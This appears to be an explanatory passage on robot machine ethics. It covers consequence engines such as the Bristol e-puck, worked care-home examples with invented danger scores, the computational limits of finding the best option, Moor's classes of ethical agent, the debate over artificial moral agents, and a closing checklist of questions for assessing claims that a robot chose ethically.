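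## Deciding whether the choice is the most ethical one

The standards and laws on robots do not require an ethical module, so they contain no test for a maker's claim that its robot picks the most ethical action. Researchers use similar words. Dennis and colleagues describe the consequence engine as selecting "the most ethical option", and their proofs confirm that it follows its ranking. What the engine does is narrower than that phrase suggests. It picks the best action on its list, according to its own predictions, as far ahead as it looks, by the values that people gave it. In symbols:

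choice = the action a in A with the lowest V(P(a, H))

Here A is the list of candidate actions and H is the prediction horizon. P(a, H) is the outcome the simulation predicts for action a within that time, and V is the rule that turns an outcome into a harm score. For the 2014 e-puck, A contained 30 destinations, H was 10 seconds, P came from the Stage simulator, and V was a formula the engineers wrote.

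### Changing one part at a time

In this example, a man with a walking frame is heading for a wet patch on the left side of a care-home corridor, and a delivery robot is nearby. The robot can carry on with its delivery, block his path, or move up on his left so that he keeps to the dry side. It looks 10 seconds ahead, scores the danger to him under each option from 0 to 10, and picks the option with the lowest score. Each later row of the table changes one thing about this starting case to show how much depends on it. All the scores are invented.

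| Case | Carry on | Block him | Steer him right | Call out | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 8 | 1 | 2 | Not on the list | Block him |
| Longer list: the robot has a loudspeaker | 8 | 1 | 2 | 0 | Call out |
| Different prediction: he has seen the patch and will walk round it | 0 | 1 | 2 | Not on the list | Carry on |
| Longer horizon: after 60 seconds he loses patience and steps round the robot onto the patch | 8 | 8 | 2 | Not on the list | Steer him right |
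| Different values: robots must not obstruct or steer residents without consent | 8 | Forbidden | Forbidden | Not on the list | Carry on |

The robot carries on in two of these cases. In one, the man has seen the patch and doesn't need help. In the other, he will probably slip, but under the consent rule the robot isn't allowed to stop him. A nurse watching from the end of the corridor would see the robot do the same thing both times.

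Facts can settle some of these differences. The man either has seen the patch or hasn't, and better sensing could let the robot detect which. Engineers can also add actions to the list. This never worsens the result by the layer's own scores, because the old choice is still available, but it can worsen the real result, since a longer list makes it more likely that some action scores well only because of a bad forecast. No measurement, however, can show whether a care home should let a robot obstruct its residents.

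In Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (2015), Winfield quotes the philosopher Rebecca Reilly-Cooper's response to the Bristol group's paper. She points out that the robot's design assumes a consequentialist approach to ethics. She guesses that most moral philosophers would give consequences at least some importance, so the robot is "capable of attending to one kind of moral consideration". She distinguishes this from the much stronger claim that it can choose the right action all things considered. In the corridor, the danger score measures the man's chance of injury but leaves out how he feels about a machine standing in his way.

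### What a bounded environment provides

Limiting where a robot works makes most of the formula easier to get right. In a single corridor, engineers can list every movement the robot can make, walk the floor to record the hazards, and compare thousands of forecasts with what residents did. In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, Moor says that computers' lack of common sense is probably the most serious objection to robot ethics, because computers cope much better with well-defined settings than with open ones. In a small enough setting, designers can supply the common sense themselves, for example by marking wet floors as slippery.

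The most ethical action depends on values as well as on forecasts of what each action will do. One care home may promise families that it will prevent falls, while another promises residents that they can take their own risks. Robots in the two homes should behave differently, even if they have the same list of actions, the same map and equally accurate forecasts. Go does not raise this problem, because its rules define what counts as winning. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) note in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* that even AlphaGo's designers may not know its next move, but that this causes no moral problem because the program only plays Go.

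Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that their engine relies on priorities somebody else has set and can't work out what is ethical from first principles. If a programmer ranked the carpet above the residents, the engine would protect the carpet first.

They also admit that it ignores context, so it judges an outcome equally bad whatever the circumstances. They expect this to be too simple for a home, where privacy can conflict with the need to report a problem. Opening the door of an occupied bathroom is normally a serious intrusion, but a woman who has fallen inside may welcome it. In a bounded setting, engineers can treat these as two separate outcomes with different scores. But they have to anticipate each circumstance, and ten yes-or-no circumstances can combine in 1,024 ways.

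### A good first move with a bad second one

The third limit is the lack of foresight that left the robot on the wrong side of the hole in the grid world. This problem can occur without a hole or an unlucky layout.

In a care-home lounge, a robot stands between a man in an armchair and a woman lifting a heavy tray of hot tea. She will strain her wrist if she carries it. If the robot takes the tray, its arms will be full for 20 seconds, until it reaches a table. In 15 seconds, the man will try to stand up, and he will fall unless the robot steadies him. The robot adds up the danger to both people.

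| First action | Danger in the first 10 seconds | Options when he stands up | Lowest total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the tray | 0 | Let him fall (8), or drop the hot tea to catch him (9) | 8 |
| Leave the tray with her | 2 | Let him fall (8), or steady him (0) | 2 |

An engine that simulates 10 seconds ahead compares 0 with 2, so the robot takes the tray. Five seconds later, the man's fall comes within the engine's horizon, but the robot's arms will stay full for another 15 seconds and it can no longer prevent the fall safely. Frequent replanning doesn't help, because the first action has removed the good option.

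A longer horizon alone doesn't help either. If the engine looks 30 seconds ahead but still simulates one action at a time, the man falls in both simulations. Taking the tray then scores 8, while leaving it scores 10 because the simulated robot does nothing else, so the robot takes the tray again. It can find the better plan only by simulating "leave the tray, then steady him" as a sequence.

Simulating sequences of moves takes far more computing than simulating single moves. At the speed of the e-puck robot's simulator, testing every two-move sequence with 30 options per move would take about 15 seconds, and testing every three-move sequence would take nearly 8 minutes.

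### How fast the options multiply

Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, studies what this kind of growth means for moral machines. Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if the number of steps needed to solve it grows no faster than a fixed power of its size n, such as n² or n³, and intractable if it grows faster, for example as 2ⁿ.

Stenseke illustrates the difference with a salad bar. A customer who picks every ingredient that tastes good by itself needs only one check per ingredient. But sun-dried tomatoes and pineapple can both taste good alone and terrible together, so the customer has to consider every combination to be sure of making the best salad. Thirty ingredients give 2³⁰ − 1 combinations, or just over a billion, and checking one per second would take 34 years. A care robot has the same problem if it must choose which of 30 jobs to do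 in an afternoon and the jobs affect one another. For example, airing a resident's room and giving her a bath may each be good for her, but doing both in January could make her too cold.

Faster computers don't solve this. At a billion combinations a second, checking every combination of 50 ingredients takes 13 days, and each further ingredient doubles the time. (Stenseke gives 37 billion years for 60 ingredients, but at that speed it would take about 37 years.) Similar difficulties arise when a machine has to work out causes from uncertain evidence, or act among others who are choosing their own strategies. Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible, and cites Brundage's *Limitations and risks of machine ethics* (2014) as an earlier, less formal discussion of the computational limits.

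This argument counts strongly against claiming that a choice is the most ethical one, but much less against building the layer. Stenseke presents the problem as a trade-off between the ideal and the feasible, in which a machine may have to settle for an answer that is good enough. People have to do the same. Moor (2007) had already argued in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* that robots can be competent without being perfect, and that computers often have procedures for finding an acceptable answer where no algorithm finds the best one.

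Whether a robot can find the best option also depends on how many options there are. Five jobs have only 31 combinations, so a robot can check them all and find the best one by its own scores. In a larger problem, an honest maker would state how many options the layer compared and how it picked them.

### Moor's four classes of ethical agent

A robot that reliably finds the best-scoring action may still not be reasoning about ethics. Researchers usually discuss this question using Moor's four classes of ethical agent.

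| Class | What puts an agent in it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical impact agent | Its actions have ethical consequences, whether or not anyone intended them | A watch that helps its owner to be on time |
| Implicit ethical agent | Its design includes ethical considerations, usually about safety or security | A cash machine that gives out the right amount |
| Explicit ethical agent | It processes ethical information about a variety of situations and can resolve conflicts between principles | Asimov's fictional robots |
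| Full ethical agent | It makes ethical judgements and has consciousness, intentionality and free will | A normal adult human |

On Robohub, Winfield calls the Bristol robot an "ethical zombie" because it has to follow its programmers' rules and can't justify its decisions afterwards. But he argues that it is an explicit ethical agent because it models the consequences of each possible action and applies ethical rules to choose among them, which he counts as reasoning about ethics. Dennis and Fisher also treat consequence engines as explicit.

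Dennis and colleagues' engine supports this view, because an engineer can change its decisions just by swapping "human" and "robot" in its priority list. The alarm that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground has no such list, because its designers did all the ethical reasoning before they built it.

Moor's wording gives a reason to doubt that the e-puck was an explicit ethical agent. He associates implicit agents with automatic responses to fixed situations, and explicit agents with general principles that they adjust or interpret for different situations. The e-puck had one rule and faced one kind of hazard. Moor wrote in 2007 that explicit ethical robots were still futuristic.

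Dyrkolbotn, Pedersen and Slavkovik (2018), in *On the distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agency*, set a different test, on which the robot also fails. They argue that a machine is only implicitly ethical if people give it a table of numbers for the possible outcomes and it calculates the best course of action. On their account, an agent facing a choice is explicitly ethical if it meets two conditions:

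- The theory that best predicts its behaviour picks out some of its options as ethical.
- Nobody can guarantee that it will always choose one of those options.

Under the second condition, a proof that the engine always follows its ranking is a reason to call it implicit. The test has a legal purpose. If a maker can guarantee how a machine behaves, any failure is a defect and the law on faulty products applies, as it does when a toaster electrocutes someone. If the machine relies on its own judgement, a bad result doesn't prove a defect, and Dyrkolbotn and colleagues think the law would need something closer to the standard of care that applies to people.

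The test may suit lawyers, but it gives strange results as an account of reasoning. A robot could stop being an explicit ethical agent once somebody finished a proof about it, even if its code had not changed. An unreliable robot could also qualify when a reliable one did not. Dyrkolbotn and colleagues define agency from an outside observer's viewpoint, so they might accept that a robot's class depends on what observers know.

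Moor allows that the difference between implicit and explicit ethical agents may sometimes be a matter of degree, and this robot is best described as between the two. It stores ethical priorities separately and uses them to decide, which an alarm doesn't do, but it can't interpret them for a new kind of situation.

As a practical test, Moor also suggests judging a robot's competence mainly by the justifications it gives, because people often disagree about the right answer. The later Bristol robot partly meets this test because it logged the comparisons behind each choice. Its log can show that every other action would have left the person in more danger, but it contains no argument for putting her safety first.

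### Safe robots or moral ones

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins object to building artificial moral agents, which they define as robots that reason about moral questions without a person's input at the time. They argue that preventing harm is a matter of safety. Lifts have sensors that stop the doors closing on people, and lawnmowers have guards over the blades, but nobody calls either moral. Calling a robot moral may also lead people to believe that it cares about them. They would call such machines "safe robots" and rely on safety features or limits on where people use them.

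Many of the actions an ethical layer blocks, such as driving into a wall, are ordinary safety matters, and in these cases the layer works like the guard on a lawnmower. But a robot may also have to decide whether to bump into one person to prevent a worse injury. A lawnmower guard never makes that kind of decision, which involves ranking harms even if the robot's maker doesn't describe it that way.

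Their second remedy, changing the setting, is harder to argue against. The engineers already had the e-puck's hole on a map, and people can usually fence off a hole once they know where it is. A fence works continuously and doesn't require a theory of ethics. The layer is most useful for dangers that people can't fence off, such as a trolley rolling across a room, but the Bristol trials didn't include any.

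Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also distinguish being in a morally charged situation from having a moral role. A therapy dog in a care home is in such a situation, but nobody expects it to reason about ethics. Corti, an AI system, listens to emergency calls for signs of a heart attack, but the operator still decides what to do.

Poulsen and colleagues published replies by eight authors, who agree that the research is worthwhile but disagree about its use. Ben Byford accepts the Corti example but notes that in many other settings, such as automated driving, people can't react fast enough to decide. Fabio Fossa argues that the task determines whether a machine has a moral role. In his view, if a job requires moral judgement when a person does it, delegating the job to an autonomous machine also delegates that judgement.

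Susan Leigh Anderson and Michael Anderson would keep people in charge of some decisions, such as those where there is no agreement about the ethics. Adam Poulsen would let robots make ethical decisions only in limited situations that people have defined in advance. He includes care robots but excludes surgical ones, because a change of plan during an operation could injure the patient.

Time is the main practical difference between these examples. An operator can read Corti's warning and think about it for a moment, so the system doesn't need a moral role. The robot at the hole has a few seconds. People can still make the moral decision, but only earlier, when they write and approve the ranking.

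Van Wynsberghe and Robbins want a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills, to protect the public while academics study the issues. Winfield's later position is close to theirs. He had once written that robots could not be ethical, but by 2013 he had completely changed his mind, and in 2015 he still saw huge potential for good in explicit ethical agents. In his reply to van Wynsberghe and Robbins, however, he defends the research as science that tests whether a computer can model moral behaviour, and is sceptical about using such machines in the real world. Winfield's doubts, published in 2018, came from the risk of tampering. That risk is a reason not to sell the robot, but it doesn't affect whether the robot chose well at the hole.

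### When people disagree about the values

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins argue that machines could be better than people at moral reasoning only if there were a standard of moral truth to judge them by, and that every account of how we could know such truths faces serious objections. They give the example of an elderly person at home who asks a robot for a fourth glass of wine. By fetching it, the robot might be doing its job or contributing to a poor choice about health. The answer depends on whether health or freedom is ranked first.

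The narrower claim about the layer, that the robot followed the policy she and her family agreed on, can be true whatever philosophers conclude about moral truth. But agreement doesn't make a policy right, because a family might agree to one that suits them better than it suits her.

Dennis and Fisher accept that, without an agreed framework for morality, the best we can hope for is that a system that weighs ethical features reaches the right outcome most of the time. Even that standard requires people to be able to recognise the right outcome.

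People who rank values differently can still agree on an action. In the corridor, a care home that puts safety first would have the robot block the man, and one that puts freedom first would have it carry on. If the robot has a loudspeaker, both would have it call out, which leaves him safe and free to choose his own way. An engineer should check whether a better option is missing from the list before anyone argues about whether robots may obstruct residents. Running the layer with several rankings that reasonable people hold will show which decisions depend on the disagreement.

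Where the disagreement matters, someone has to decide who should choose. Moor distinguishes whether a robot can decide competently from whether it should decide. A robot might be good at choosing a woman's next meal, but she could still justifiably want to choose it herself. The same applies to her wine. The case for letting the robot act is stronger when someone is about to fall into a hole, because there is no time to ask and almost anyone would rather be bumped than fall.

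### Questions for an assessor

An assessor who hears that a robot chose the most ethical action can ask the maker for the following:

| Question | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|
| Which actions did the layer compare? | The full list, with the reasons for leaving out obvious ones such as calling for help |
| What did it predict for each action? | Its forecasts for that decision, and a record of how often similar forecasts came true |
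| How far ahead did it look, and did it consider its own next move? | The horizon, and test cases in which a good first action removes a better second one |
| Who chose the values, and who approved them? | The names of the people responsible, including some of those who live or work with the robot |
| What do the scores leave out? | A list of concerns such as privacy, promises and freedom, with the way the robot handles each |
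| Would another reasonable ranking have changed the choice? | The same decision, run again with rankings that other people affected would accept |
| Did the robot have to be the one to decide? | A reason why nobody could have been asked in time |
| Could someone have removed the danger instead? | A safety review that considered fences, covers and changes to the robot's route |
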